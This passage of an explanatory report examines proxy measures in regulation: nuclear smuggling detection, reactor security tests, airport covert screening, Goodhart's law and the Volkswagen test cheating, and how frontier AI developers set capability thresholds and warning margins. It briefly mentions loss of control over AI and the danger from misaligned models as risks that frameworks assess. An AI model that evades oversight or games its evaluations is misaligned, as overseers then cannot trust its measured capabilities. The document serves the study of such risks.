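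But nobody can calculate a detection probability from border records, because they don't include the smugglers who got through. The National Research Council instead proposed using models to simulate many attack plans, based on data about how well each part of the defence performs. The US military evaluates its nuclear missiles in a similar way. It picks a missile at random, replaces the warhead with an electronic simulator, fires the missile into the Pacific and uses the results in models of a war that it can't rehearse. For the detection architecture, the data would come from equipment tests, exercises and red teams, whose members play the attackers. The committee judged that the office's existing tests provided a basis for evaluating components but were not enough to validate the effectiveness of the whole architecture.

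The committee accepted proxies only if agencies could link them directly to an objective, which is difficult here. It suggested two for border detection: the share of ports with radiation monitors and the number of smuggling attempts that officials stop. Agencies can learn little from the first about smugglers who avoid ports. The second depends on both the number of attempts and the detection rate. Five seizures a year could come from ten attempts with a 50% detection rate or from fifty with a 10% rate, and a year without any could mean that nobody tried or that everybody got through.

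### What measuring deterrence would require

Good detection may prevent attacks that nobody ever attempts. The office wanted to count this benefit, so it asked the committee how to measure deterrence. According to the National Research Council, an analyst would need at least the following:

- the attackers' objectives, and how much they value each type of attack
- how likely they think each attack is to succeed
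- how much risk they are willing to take
- the rule by which they choose between attacks
- how much of the risk would move to other targets

Most of these are beliefs and preferences of people who are hiding from the analyst. The committee compared the problem with research on capital punishment, although murders are at least common enough to count. Another of the Council's committees had reviewed 30 years of that research and concluded that nobody can interpret the relationship between murder rates and penalties without knowing how potential murderers perceive the penalties.

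The committee found no credible or peer-reviewed model of deterrence. It suggested assuming that an attack becomes less likely as it becomes more expensive, and then estimating how much the defences add to the attackers' costs. This assumption is plausible, but it isn't enough to estimate how many attacks a given increase in cost would prevent.

It could also count a rise in expected deaths as a success. Suppose new detectors persuade a group to abandon a nuclear plot that had a 1% chance of killing 100,000 people, or 1,000 expected deaths. The group chooses a biological attack instead, with a 20% chance of killing 10,000, or 2,000 expected deaths. A nuclear attack now has a higher cost and is less likely, but expected deaths have doubled. The committee warned about such displacement, but its own plan shows how hard it is to decide what counts as an improvement. One objective was to divert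 attacks to targets where they would do less harm, and another was to avoid transferring risk to other nations. If terrorists gave up on New York and attacked a smaller foreign city, the plan would meet the first objective but fail the second.

The EPA's water-security office avoided this difficulty. It recognised that strong security deters attackers but didn't tie any performance objective to deterrence.

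### From one office to none

A 2018 law, reproduced by GovInfo, abolished the detection office before it had settled these questions and transferred its functions to a new Countering Weapons of Mass Destruction Office. Los Angeles Times' *Trump administration has gutted programs aimed at detecting weapons of mass destruction* (2019) found that the Department of Homeland Security had cut or dismantled several programmes without rigorously reviewing the vulnerabilities this might create. In Defense Daily's *After Lapse, DHS Office Renewing Focus On Nuke Detection Architecture*, the new office's acting head acknowledged that the office had lost its focus on assessing nuclear risks and promised to restore it.

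GAO's *Countering Weapons of Mass Destruction* (2022), a report by Congress's auditors, recommended that the office rebuild its ability to analyse gaps in the architecture. It also reported that new radiation monitors for ports were more than three years late. The new monitors were meant to reduce nuisance alarms, which harmless radioactivity in ordinary goods can trigger, but in tests they produced more of these alarms than the existing monitors.

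By July 2025 the office had a written procedure for finding gaps, which it intended to apply every year when it prepared its budget. It also had a plan for checking its models with other agencies, as the committee had recommended in 2013. The office then lost its budget; the Congressional Research Service's *Department of Homeland Security Appropriations* (2026) reports that the administration proposed dismantling the office and Congress agreed.

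The equipment is still funded. The Senate Appropriations Committee's *Division C-Department of Homeland Security Appropriations Act, 2026* lists about $38 million for radiation detection systems under the customs agency. Coyle (2026), in *DHS CWMD Office to Close*, considers it sensible to give the monitors to customs and the training programmes to FEMA, the emergency management agency. But he expects the overall effort to lose influence, because a civil-service coordinator now does the job an assistant secretary used to do. In 2013 the committee complained that nobody was clearly accountable for the architecture's design. Without someone accountable for the design, nobody is well placed to estimate the chance that a smuggler gets past every agency's defences.

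### Assuming that the attack happens

Nuclear regulators write a design basis threat, which describes the attackers a power plant must be able to defeat, and assume that those attackers will come instead of estimating how often terrorists will attack. The NRC's public version includes well-trained people who are willing to die, carry automatic weapons and explosives, and may have help from an employee. It also covers vehicle bombs and cyberattacks, but the number of attackers is secret.

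The expected harm from attacks on a plant is:

frequency of attack × (1 − system effectiveness) × harm from a successful attack

The core damage goal limits how often an accident begins and runs its course. A design basis threat removes frequency from the calculation by setting the probability of an attack to one, which leaves the regulator to judge the defence. Security engineers calculate its effectiveness as:

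system effectiveness = probability of interruption × probability of neutralisation

Interruption means that guards confront the attackers before they can finish. It depends on timing as well as detection. Suppose attackers need eight minutes to get from the outer fence to the equipment they want to destroy, and guards need five minutes to respond. An alarm at the fence leaves three minutes to spare, but an alarm at an inner door two minutes from the target comes too late, so only sensors that attackers pass in the first three minutes count. If two such sensors detect an intruder with probabilities of 75% and 60% and fail independently, the probability of interruption is 1 − 0.25 × 0.40 = 0.9.

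Neutralisation means that the guards then stop the attackers, by killing them, capturing them or making them flee. If the guards manage this in 80% of confrontations:

0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72

The defence would defeat 72% of such attacks. Even perfect sensors would raise that only to 80%, because the guards would still lose a fifth of the fights.

Assuming that sensors fail independently is even riskier here than assuming it of safeguards in reactor safety. A flood disables two generators by accident, but attackers can look for a single cable to cut or employee to bribe to disable both sensors. They can also choose their path, so the plant's figure has to be that of its weakest path. If one path has an effectiveness of 0.72 and another 0.4, better sensors on the first won't help against attackers who know about the second.

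An effectiveness of 0.72 also applies only to the attackers in the description. Guards who win 80% of fights against the specified team might win only 40% against a team twice as large, which would halve the plant's effectiveness to 0.36. The regulator's choice of attacker can therefore matter as much as the quality of the guards. That choice depends partly on what a private company can reasonably be expected to resist. The NRC doesn't require plants to defend against an enemy state, and it left deliberate airliner crashes out of the design basis threat. In 2006 congressional auditors criticised how it had revised the threat after September 2001. The agency's staff had dropped some weapons from a draft after the industry objected, which made it look as though they had based the decision on feasibility rather than on intelligence about terrorists.

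The method also does not account for attackers switching to other targets. If every nuclear plant reached 0.95, a rational group might attack a chemical works instead, and the nuclear regulator's figures would show only the improvement at nuclear plants.

### What mock attacks can prove

The NRC tests plant security in force-on-force exercises. A trained team with laser-equipped weapons tries to reach and "destroy" enough safety equipment to cause core damage, while the plant's guards try to stop it. Since 2005, federal law has required such a test at every plant at least every three years. eNews Park Forest reports 25 of these inspections in 2010, and Three Mile Island Alert's *NRC Publishes Annual Report to Congress on Nuclear Security Inspections* reports 18 full inspections at power plants in 2021.

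These numbers are small for estimating a probability. A plant with an effectiveness of 0.72 would defeat three mock attacks in a row 37% of the time, and a plant with an effectiveness of only 0.5 would do so 12.5% of the time. To show with 95% confidence that its effectiveness was at least 0.9, a plant would have to defeat 29 mock attacks in a row without changing its guards or fences.

The defenders also have the advantage of knowing when an exercise will take place, because the plant needs a second shift of guards with real ammunition to protect the site during the exercise. Participants on both sides know that nobody will die, but it is unclear which side this helps. The NRC said in 2023 that it was working to make the exercises more realistic and would continue to assess whether the design basis threat needed changing.

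Because plants are warned of mock attacks in advance, a defeat for the guards is more informative than a win. During the 1990s, mock attackers exposed serious weaknesses at nearly half of the plants they tested, even though the plants had months to prepare. The guards would probably have done worse against a surprise attack by equally capable attackers.

A test can also mislead by using the wrong attacker. Shea points out that a red team that smuggles a small amount of nuclear material past a detection system designed to find large amounts reveals a limitation but doesn't show whether the system does its job. The reverse mistake is more dangerous, because a plant can pass every exercise based on the official threat description and still be defenceless against a method the description leaves out.

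Outsiders can check little of this. By law, the NRC reports the results to Congress each year in a classified and an unclassified version. RadWaste Monitor reports that 136 of the 138 findings from the NRC's 2015 security inspections fell into the lowest categories of significance, but the agency withheld the details. Secrecy makes sense because a list of weak points would help an attacker, but it also means the public has to trust how the agency categorized the findings.

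### Do failed tests predict successful attacks?

Airport checkpoints can be tested much more often than nuclear plants. Investigators from the Department of Homeland Security pose as passengers and try to carry weapons or imitation bombs past the screeners. In 2015 ABC News reported that they had succeeded in 67 of 70 attempts. In a later round in 2017, screeners reportedly failed around 80% of the tests. Both figures come from leaks because the department classified the official results.

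If the 2015 figure is right, three detections in 70 attempts imply, with 95% confidence, a true detection rate between about 1% and 12% for tests of that kind, so chance can't explain how few were detected. The department's inspector general told Congress that the testers were auditors with no special knowledge or training, so terrorists who had practised might have done at least as well. But a real attacker, unlike an auditor, risks prison and may be nervous enough to attract attention.

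The larger difficulty with covert tests is that they measure only whether an attacker can get through a checkpoint, which is one step in an attack. One man in 2001 and another in 2009 carried bombs through screening at European airports and boarded flights to the United States. Both attacks failed because the men couldn't set off their bombs properly and people around them overpowered them. A covert test would have counted each case as a security failure, although everyone on board survived. The tests also leave out intelligence work and watch lists, which may stop attackers before they reach an airport.

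No bomb carried through a US checkpoint destroyed an airliner between September 2001 and the 2015 tests. If screeners missed most weapons, the weapons they caught can't be the main reason. Perhaps very few people tried, or perhaps the checkpoints deterred people who overestimated them. The leak gave any such people a much better estimate of their chances. No wave of attacks followed, which suggests that overestimating the screeners hadn't deterred many attackers, but this evidence is weak because the screeners also received new training that summer.

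## What makes a proxy good enough to regulate by?

The covert tests at US airports measured how often screeners missed a weapon, but officials could infer little from them about how many attacks would succeed. In CAST, doctors counted extra heartbeats accurately but wrongly inferred the risk of death from them. Accuracy is therefore not enough, and decision analysts have tried to list what else a good measure needs.

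### Two published lists

Keeney and Gregory (2005), in *Selecting Attributes to Measure the Achievement of Objectives*, complain that people typically give the choice of measure too little thought. They name five desirable properties, which the National Research Council summarises roughly as follows:

- Unambiguous: each value of the measure has a clear relationship to the consequences it describes.
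- Comprehensive: the measure covers the full range of possible consequences, and any value judgements built into it are reasonable.
- Direct: it describes the consequence people care about.
- Operational: people can obtain the data in practice and use them to weigh one aim against another.
- Understandable: people can grasp the measure and explain it to others.

The Council's list starts with who will use a measure and for what. The measure should then have a clear link to outcomes and be understandable, reproducible, quantifiable and verifiable. The committee ranks the link to outcomes above the other four properties, and suggests checking for it by asking why an agency is doing something. An agency has to explain why it wants more radiation detectors, but not why it wants fewer people to die.

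The committee says the two lists match reasonably well, and that its own call for reproducible and flexible measures implies "comprehensive." That seems too generous, because a measure can be reproducible without being comprehensive. Two inspectors can count the detectors at every seaport and always agree on the number, but the count doesn't cover smugglers who cross a land border.

The sharpest conflict is between making a measure direct and making it operational. Deaths are the most direct measure of reactor safety, for example, but core damage frequency is easier to estimate. Comprehensive measures can also be hard to understand. An index combining deaths, cancers and abandoned land would cover more of the harm, but few people could say what a fall from 60 to 55 meant.

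An indirect measure can still be useful if somebody has tested its link to the outcome. The committee's example is the number of equipment-sharing agreements that US states sign before a disaster. This measure only counts documents, but the EPA had shown that it was directly related to how fast neighbouring states could send help.

Neither list includes resistance to gaming. Keeney and Gregory wanted to compare the consequences of different options, and measuring an option doesn't change it. But companies react when a regulator sets a limit.

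### Eight tests

The two lists and the failures in medicine, food safety and security suggest eight tests for a proxy:

- **Causal link to the harm.** A proxy passes if experiments or well-understood physics show that changing it changes the harm.
- **Coverage of all important paths.** Analysts should list the known paths to the harm and set separate limits for any that the proxy misses. The limits on altitude errors failed this test when controllers put two aircraft at the same height over Brazil.
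- **Sensitivity.** The proxy must reveal a dangerous change while the regulator can still act. Deaths per mile are too slow for automated cars whose software changes every few months.
- **Reproducibility.** Independent teams should get results close enough to lead to the same decision.
- **Resistance to gaming.** A proxy passes if the cheapest way to improve the number also reduces the harm. It fails if a company can improve the number more cheaply by changing only what happens during the test.
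- **A margin that matches the uncertainty.** The goal should still protect people when analysts use pessimistic values for the uncertain inputs. The margin of 1.67 for prompt deaths fails at a site with two reactors.
- **A known domain of validity.** The regulator should be able to state where the link holds and notice when conditions change. Progression-free survival became a poorer guide to survival in colorectal cancer once patients had more drugs to try afterwards.
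- **A later check against outcomes.** Somebody should compare the proxy with the harm, or with the closest event they can count, and revise the goal if the two diverge. FSIS made this comparison for Salmonella and found no visible fall in illness.

### How targets change what they measure

In a 1975 paper on monetary policy, the British economist Charles Goodhart wrote that a statistical pattern tends to break down once somebody tries to use it to control events. The better-known version, that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target, came later. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025) traces it to a reformulation by Keith Hoskin that Marilyn Strathern popularised.

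Campbell's law, named after the American psychologist Donald Campbell, is that the more officials rely on a number to make decisions, the more pressure there is to corrupt it, and the more it distorts the activity it is supposed to monitor. For example, some American police departments came under pressure to raise the share of crimes they solved. A burglar caught in the act could then get a lighter sentence by confessing to unsolved burglaries, possibly including some he hadn't committed.

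*Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) separates several mechanisms that these laws combine. Regulators can counter each in different ways.

A proxy can mislead even when everyone is honest, because selecting for high measurements also selects for measurement error. Suppose that water plants remove 4 logs of Cryptosporidium on average, and that true removal varies between plants about as much as the measurement error does. A plant that measures 5 logs probably achieves only about 4.5, because very high results tend to include errors in the plant's favor. About three times as many oocysts then get through as the measurement suggests. *Embedded Agency* (2019) describes this as seemingly the easiest form of proxy failure to beat, since a statistician who knows the size of the errors can adjust for them.

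The adjustment is harder if a few errors are enormous. Imagine 1,000 filters with accurate sensors, except for five broken sensors that always show 8 logs, more than any filter achieves. A regulator who accepts the 50 filters with the highest readings gets 45 excellent ones, but one who accepts only the top five gets the filters with broken sensors, which are no better than average. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) models the measure as the true goal plus an error. It finds only a very weak form of Goodhart's law when errors are normally distributed. But if extreme errors are common enough compared with extreme values of the goal, the measure and the goal are negatively correlated among the top scores.

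A proxy can also fail when conditions leave the range in which its relationship to the harm held. Manheim and Garrabrant's example is a wind gauge that reads too low once the wind exceeds the speed it was built for, so its readings no longer predict damage in the same way. Sometimes the relationship itself is different outside the observed range. In other cases, analysts fitted a simple curve that was accurate only within that range. This failure is harder to anticipate than ordinary measurement error because all the data may look reassuring until conditions leave the range.

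The regulator's own intervention can also break the link between the proxy and the harm. Manheim and Garrabrant point out that if someone uses wind speeds to choose a site for windmills, the windmills may then slow the wind. The heart drugs in CAST may be a similar case. Extra beats were partly a sign of a damaged heart, and suppressing them did not repair the damage.

### Deliberate manipulation

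Issues in Science and Technology's *Escaping AI's Measurement Trap* uses Volkswagen's diesel cars to illustrate how a measure can be manipulated. In 2015 the EPA learned that the company's engineers had written software to cheat on emissions tests. The software detected when a test was under way, partly from the position of the steering wheel, and changed how the engine ran until the test ended. On the road, the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides, which damage people's lungs.

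Every car in the laboratory test followed the same prescribed sequence of speeds, which made the test highly reproducible but also easy for software to recognise. Researchers at West Virginia University found the discrepancy between laboratory and road results by driving cars on ordinary roads with portable instruments. More precise laboratory measurements would not have revealed it.

Regulators can correct for some manipulation if they know what it costs. Hennessy and Goodhart (2023), in *Goodhart's Law and Machine Learning*, model people who can inflate a measurement before someone uses it to score them. Suppose each unit of the measurement adds β points to the score, and inflating it by a units costs c × a²/2. A person gains most from:

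a = β/c, which raises the score by β²/c.

If β is 2 and c is 4, each person inflates their measurement by half a unit and gains one point. The scorer can recover the correct scores by subtracting one point from everyone. But each person still puts effort worth half a point into manipulation, because the scorer would deduct the point even from someone who stopped.

The same formula supports using several measures. If the scorer splits the weight of 2 evenly between two measures that are equally hard to inflate, the total gain halves, from 4/c to 2/c. Issues in Science and Technology also recommends several measures, because they reveal when one improves at the expense of another.

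The correction assumes that manipulation costs everyone the same known amount, which Volkswagen's regulators could not assume. Once Volkswagen had written its software, copying it to another car cost almost nothing, while honest manufacturers didn't manipulate their results at all. Deducting the same amount from every manufacturer would have punished the honest ones and left Volkswagen's cars on sale, so random road tests were a better remedy.

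### When a rule's wording no longer fits its purpose

Legislators have a related problem when they define what a rule covers. *The Governance Misspecification Problem* describes rules whose proxy terms fail to serve the rules' purpose. Such a rule can cover too little. For example, the Outer Space Treaty of 1967 banned the United States and the Soviet Union from placing nuclear weapons in Earth orbit. The Soviet Union then developed missiles that followed an orbital path but came down before completing an orbit, so they didn't count as being "in orbit".

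A rule can also cover too much. In 2011 Nevada defined autonomous vehicles so broadly that the definition included ordinary new cars with automatic collision avoidance. The legislature had to repeal the law and write a new one.

The number in a rule can also become outdated. In 1991 the United States restricted exports of computers that could perform more than 195 million theoretical operations per second, because other countries might use them to design nuclear weapons. As ordinary computers became faster, the government raised the limit six times, to 85,000 million in 2000. By then buyers could connect many unrestricted computers into a cluster that outperformed most supercomputers. A higher limit couldn't fix this, because the speed of a single computer no longer showed what a buyer could calculate. The government still kept this measure until 2006.

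*The Governance Misspecification Problem* proposes using fewer proxies where possible, stating a rule's purpose in its text, reviewing rules regularly and letting agencies update them quickly. Of these proposals, fast updating has the clearest supporting example. In October 2022 the US Commerce Department restricted exports of advanced chips to China, and Nvidia redesigned its chips to stay within the limits. A year later the department extended the restrictions to those chips, and the new rule took effect in less than a week. But an agency that skips the usual consultation to move faster may miss objections that would have improved the rule.

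The case for purpose clauses is weaker. The paper concedes that there is little empirical evidence either way, and one of its own examples suggests that a purpose clause would probably not override an explicit exclusion. A 1992 law required royalties on digital recorders, but its definition of a recording excluded those stored on computer hard drives. When record companies sued the maker of an early MP3 player, the court recognised that its reading would "effectively eviscerate the Act" but still followed the definition.

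Regular reviews could have caught that mistake, but according to the paper, agencies often treat them as a formality. *Issues in Science and Technology* suggests sunset clauses, under which a measure expires unless somebody shows that it still works. This puts pressure on the agency to do the review, although a missed deadline could leave the public without any limit.

### Four proxies compared

The eight tests give very different results for four proxies:

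| Test | Core damage frequency | Pathogen log removal | Arrhythmia suppression | Share of ports with radiation detectors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Causal link | Pass: in water-cooled reactors, most large releases start with core damage | Pass: people can't catch an infection from oocysts that treatment removes or kills | Fail: drugs that suppressed extra beats increased deaths | Partial: a detector helps only if smugglers pass it and officials act on the alarm |
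| Coverage | Partial: it leaves out unknown accident sequences and containment failures | Partial: it misses contamination that enters the pipes after treatment | Fail: it misses the drugs' other effects on the heart | Fail: it misses every route between ports |
| Sensitivity | Partial: analysts can update it for a known fault but not for an undiscovered one | Partial: turbidity can warn of a failing filter quickly, but only indirectly | Pass: a portable recorder shows the effect quickly | Fail: it stays the same when smugglers change their methods |
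| Reproducibility | Partial: teams can disagree about shared causes and human error | Partial: laboratories recover different shares of the oocysts in a sample | Partial: the number of extra beats varies from day to day | Pass: inspectors can simply count the ports |
| Resistance to gaming | Partial: the plant's owner chooses many assumptions, but the NRC can challenge them | Partial: plants take their own samples, but on a schedule fixed in advance | Partial: recordings are hard to fake, but companies can choose drugs for this effect alone | Fail: an agency can equip the easiest ports first |
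| Margin | Partial: it is fivefold for cancer at Surry, but larger reactors have less | Fail: uncertainty about infectivity alone spans two logs | Fail: no margin helps when the drug has the opposite effect on deaths | Fail: nobody derived a required share from a tolerable risk |
| Domain of validity | Partial: it suits water-cooled reactors but not some newer designs | Partial: a result for one pathogen may not apply to another | Fail: the link came from natural differences between patients, not from drug treatment | Fail: detection depends on the material and its shielding, which the share ignores |
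| Later check | Partial: analysts can study precursors and a few core melts | Partial: large outbreaks are visible, but most infections have no known source | Pass: CAST compared the proxy with deaths | Fail: nobody can count the smugglers who get through |

Proxies should not be judged by how many criteria they pass. Arrhythmia suppression passes as many as the two engineering proxies combined, but it can't be used to approve those drugs because it fails on the causal link. This supports the National Research Council's decision to rank the link to outcomes first. Core damage frequency and log removal only partly meet many of the criteria, but regulators can improve those results by adding further limits, such as the one on large early releases.

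### Is a weak proxy better than none?

Supporters of imperfect proxies point out that the alternative is often vaguer. A 55-mile-per-hour speed limit forbids some safe driving and permits some dangerous driving, but *The Governance Misspecification Problem* notes that drivers and police can apply it far more easily than an instruction to drive safely. Goodhart's law is not an argument against all targets either. The newsletter essay *goodhart as epistemologist* argues that Goodhart could hardly have opposed targets in general, given his job at the Bank of England.

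However, a poor proxy can be worse than none. The National Research Council advised against adding metrics to a nuclear detection plan that wasn't built around outcomes. The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST) is a stronger example. Without a proxy, doctors might have left the extra beats untreated, and fewer patients would have died.

The value of a merely incomplete proxy depends largely on whether the regulator adds it to other evidence or uses it as a replacement. Suppose 10 of 100 factories are dangerous, and ordinary inspections identify seven of them. A cheap proxy flags half of the dangerous factories, including, on average, half of those that inspections miss. If the regulator uses both, it will find 8.5 on average, but if it cancels the inspections to save money, it will find only five.

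The share of ports with detectors can be useful in the same limited way. Congress can use it to check whether the customs agency has installed the equipment Congress paid for. But even a share of 100% would not justify fewer patrols between the ports.

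## How are capability thresholds set for frontier AI models?

AI developers also need proxies because they are trying to prevent harms that nobody is known to have caused with a model, such as an epidemic started by an amateur. A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model at least as capable as the most advanced existing ones. A dangerous capability is one that could contribute to severe harm, such as guiding a novice through the production of a biological weapon or breaking into a power company's network. Many of these capabilities are also useful. For example, a model that helps chemists design medicines might also help someone design a toxin.

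Uplift is how much a model raises a person's success at a task over the best tools available without it, so it depends on which tools count as available. Suppose 2% of novices complete a difficult laboratory task with a search engine, 6% with the AI models already on sale and 7% with a new model. The new model's uplift is five percentage points over the search engine but only one over its competitors. If companies always compared their models with the latest competition, they could release a long series of models that each added one point. Some companies avoid this by fixing the baseline in the past. For novel weapons, the baseline in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) is a world with only the best AI models of 2023. For known biological threats, OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* uses the tools of 2021.

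### Compute, capability and risk

Regulators and developers can require extra precautions when a model passes a threshold for the computing power used to train it, its capabilities, or the risk it creates. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024), from the research organisation Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), compares these three types of threshold.

Compute thresholds are the easiest to apply, because a developer can calculate training compute before training starts. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, and California uses 10²⁶. But better training methods can produce the same ability with less compute, much as clusters of ordinary computers undermined US limits on exporting fast ones. Koessler and colleagues would use compute only as a first filter, to pick out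 models that need closer examination.

A capability threshold is closer to the harm, but how dangerous a model is also depends on how many people want to misuse it, whether they can get access and how well society has prepared. Koessler and colleagues therefore call capability an imperfect proxy for risk, though easier to evaluate than risk itself.

A risk threshold limits the probability and severity of harm directly. For example, a company might require that a model not raise the likelihood of a cyberattack causing a certain amount of damage by more than a certain number of percentage points. The company could use the same units for cyberattacks and biological weapons, and would notice if it was accepting far more risk from one than from the other. Choosing the limit in advance would also make it harder for the company to decide, after an unwelcome estimate, that the risk was acceptable.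 However, estimates of AI risk are very unreliable, and a company that must stay below a limit has a reason to produce low estimates.

Koessler and colleagues propose a compromise that has a precedent in US nuclear regulation. A company or regulator first decides how much risk is acceptable. Experts then map how a model's abilities could lead to the harm and use this to find the level of ability at which the risk would become unacceptable. That level becomes the capability threshold, and the company tests its models against it.

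As a hypothetical example, suppose a society tolerates one catastrophic biological attack in 1,000 years. Ten groups a year attempt one, and without AI each has a 1 in 100,000 chance of success, so the present risk is one successful attack in 10,000 years. A model could then make each group up to ten times as likely to succeed without exceeding the tolerated risk. The capability threshold is the level of ability that experts expect to cause that tenfold increase.

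Risk estimates that are too unreliable for deciding whether to release a model can still help a company set thresholds, because it sets them rarely and can publish its reasoning and wait for objections, whereas release decisions have deadlines. The NRC's reactor goals benefited from this openness, since anyone could redo the two divisions behind them. But the NRC also had a detailed study of the Surry plant, and AI developers have nothing comparable. In the example, if a hundred groups a year attempted an attack instead of ten, the risk would already be at the limit and no uplift would be acceptable. Koessler and colleagues accept that risk thresholds should inform capability thresholds but not determine them.

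They also found in 2024 that companies mostly considered whether a capability could cause large-scale harm and paid less attention to how likely this was. Thresholds set this way can be too strict, because other barriers may prevent the harm. Outsiders also can't tell from these thresholds how much risk a company is accepting.

### From a harm to a threshold

Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025), a report from an industry body whose members include Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, describes how developers build threat models with outside experts. A threat model is a stated path from an actor and a tool, through specified steps, to a harm. A developer could turn one into a threshold as follows:

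| Step | Biological threat model | Cyber threat model |
|---|---|---|
| Name the harm | Someone deliberately starts an epidemic that kills thousands of people | Attackers cut off a region's electricity for weeks |
| Find the step that now stops most actors | Practical laboratory skill, which people usually learn from experienced colleagues | Finding unknown flaws in well-defended systems and combining them into a complete attack |
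| State the ability that would remove it | The model enables people with a basic science education to do the laboratory work | The model carries out such an attack with little human help |
| Choose tests | Questions about why experiments failed, then harmless laboratory tasks for novices with and without the model | Searches for flaws in software under controlled conditions, then attacks on simulated networks |
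| Set an earlier warning level | The model matches experts on the questions | The model can attack poorly defended networks, or needs an expert for the hardest steps |
| Attach safeguards | Filters for dangerous requests, exemptions for vetted researchers and protection of the model against theft | Full abilities only for vetted defenders, monitoring for misuse and protection of the model against theft |

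The choice of step matters because a model's effect depends on the other obstacles an attacker faces. Suppose an attack has three steps, which a group has a 2%, 50% and 50% chance of completing, so the attack succeeds 0.5% of the time. A model that raises the 2% to 50% makes success 25 times as likely, while a model that makes one of the easier steps certain only doubles the group's chances. But experts may misjudge which step is hardest, or a model may help attackers find a path that avoids it.

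The Frontier Model Forum describes three kinds of assessment, which differ in how much they rely on expert judgement. A relative capability assessment compares a new model with an older one that the developer has already judged safe enough. This takes little time and money, and is usually sufficient for models well behind the frontier. A bottleneck assessment tests for the ability that experts consider decisive. In a threat simulation, people attempt a long sequence of steps from the threat model, with and without the AI model. This can reveal uplift even if the experts chose the wrong bottleneck, but it takes much more time and money.

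Safeguards also have to suit the threat. Software companies can fix the flaws a model finds, sometimes within days, so there is a strong case for giving defenders early access to such a model. Protecting people against a new pathogen takes longer. The same degree of uplift could therefore justify early access for many users in cybersecurity but only a few in biology.

### How early should the warning come?

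A model can cross a threshold between two rounds of tests. The warning level therefore has to be low enough that a model just below it at one test can't pass the threshold before the next. If ability doubles every d months and tests take place every t months, the necessary margin is:

margin = 2^(t/d)

If the length of tasks a model can complete doubles every four months and the developer tests every six months, that length grows by a factor of 2^1.5, or about 2.8, between tests. If the threshold is the ability to complete tasks that take an expert 40 hours, the developer should set the warning level at about 14 hours (40 / 2.8).

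This calculation assumes that ability grows at a constant rate, that the tests measure it correctly and that safeguards are ready immediately. It also requires a scale on which doubling makes sense, such as the length of tasks. A percentage of correct answers doesn't work, because a model that scores 60% can't double its score.

More pessimistic assumptions quickly increase the margin. If safeguards take three months to build, the developer needs a warning nine months ahead and a margin of 4.8. If ability doubles every three months instead of four, six-monthly tests need a margin of 4. If the tests reveal only half of a model's true ability, the margin has to double. All three assumptions together would require a margin of 16 and a warning level of 2.5 hours.

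Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists, in its analysis of the danger from misaligned models, the possibility that relevant capabilities change suddenly with scale. A margin based on past growth would not protect against a large enough jump.

Anthropic's original 2023 policy required tests whenever effective compute (training compute adjusted for better methods) had grown fourfold. It also required a fixed sixfold buffer below the next threshold. Anthropic dropped this buffer in October 2024 because the science of testing wasn't mature enough to predict how large it should be. Anthropic (2026) also acknowledges that, while the buffer was required, its tests in one domain had not been designed to establish it.

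At the same time, Anthropic extended the maximum interval between tests from three months to six. One round had finished three days late, and the company concluded that the schedule favoured frequent tests over thorough ones. With a four-month doubling time, the longer interval raises the necessary margin from 1.7 to 2.8. But if rushed tests find only half of a model's ability, testing every three months needs a margin of 3.4, so Anthropic's choice is reasonable if the extra time makes the tests much better.

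Google DeepMind uses alert thresholds, which are meant to warn it that a model may reach a critical level before the next round of tests. In 2025 Gemini 2.5 Pro reached the alert threshold for cyberattacks, and the company accelerated its work on safeguards. The EU's *Code of Practice* also requires a safety margin but doesn't specify a number. The margin has to allow for later improvements in a model and for tests that fail to bring out its full ability.

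### Who sets the levels

Anthropic published the first policy of this kind in September 2023. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, a GovAI commentary by Williams and Freund, reports that 11 other companies had similar policies by early 2026. Two laws now build on these policies. Developers can show that they comply with the EU's AI Act by following the Safety and Security chapter of the *Code of Practice*, and California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish and follow a safety framework.

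| Text | Who sets the level | What evidence triggers it | What follows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, version of July 2026 | Anthropic, with its board approving changes | Tests and other evidence, which the chief executive and a Responsible Scaling Officer judge | Filters, access controls and security measures, which cover more uses at the higher biological level |
| OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, version of April 2025 | OpenAI | Tests and expert judgement, which an internal group reviews before the leadership decides | At High, safeguards before release; at Critical, also during development |
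| Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework*, version of September 2025 | Google DeepMind | Tests that reach an alert threshold, followed by a fuller assessment | Security against theft and, before release, a reasoned case that the risk is acceptable |
| EU *Code of Practice*, July 2025 | Each developer that signs, under the supervision of the EU's AI Office | A full risk assessment before release, with later updates | If the risk is unacceptable, the developer must add safeguards or restrict or withhold the model |
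| California's SB 53, in force since January 2026 | Each large developer | The developer's assessment under its own framework | The developer must follow its framework, or the state can seek up to $1 million per violation |

Anthropic has two capability thresholds for chemical and biological weapons, which its system cards (the reports that accompany its models) call CB-1 and CB-2. A model reaches CB-1 if it can significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as a science degree, to make and use a weapon with serious potential for catastrophic damage. CB-2 concerns novel weapons that could do at least as much harm as COVID-19. To reach it, a model must be able to replace one of the few hundred world-leading specialists whom a well-funded team would otherwise have to recruit.

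OpenAI similarly rates a capability High if it could amplify existing ways of causing severe harm, and Critical if it could create unprecedented ones. It defines severe harm as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. For example, a model is Critical in cybersecurity if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected critical systems without human help. Google DeepMind sets its critical capability level for biological and similar weapons at uplift for actors with low to medium resources that leads to additional expected harm "at severe scale".

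The laws leave the thresholds to the companies. The EU code requires developers to define measurable risk tiers, including at least one that the model has not reached. Developers must cover four risks: weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation and loss of control over AI. SB 53 defines a catastrophe as more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident of certain kinds. Neither SB 53 nor the other four texts set a numerical limit on how likely a catastrophe may be, so they lack the kind of risk threshold that Koessler and colleagues recommended as a foundation.

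### Decisions in 2026

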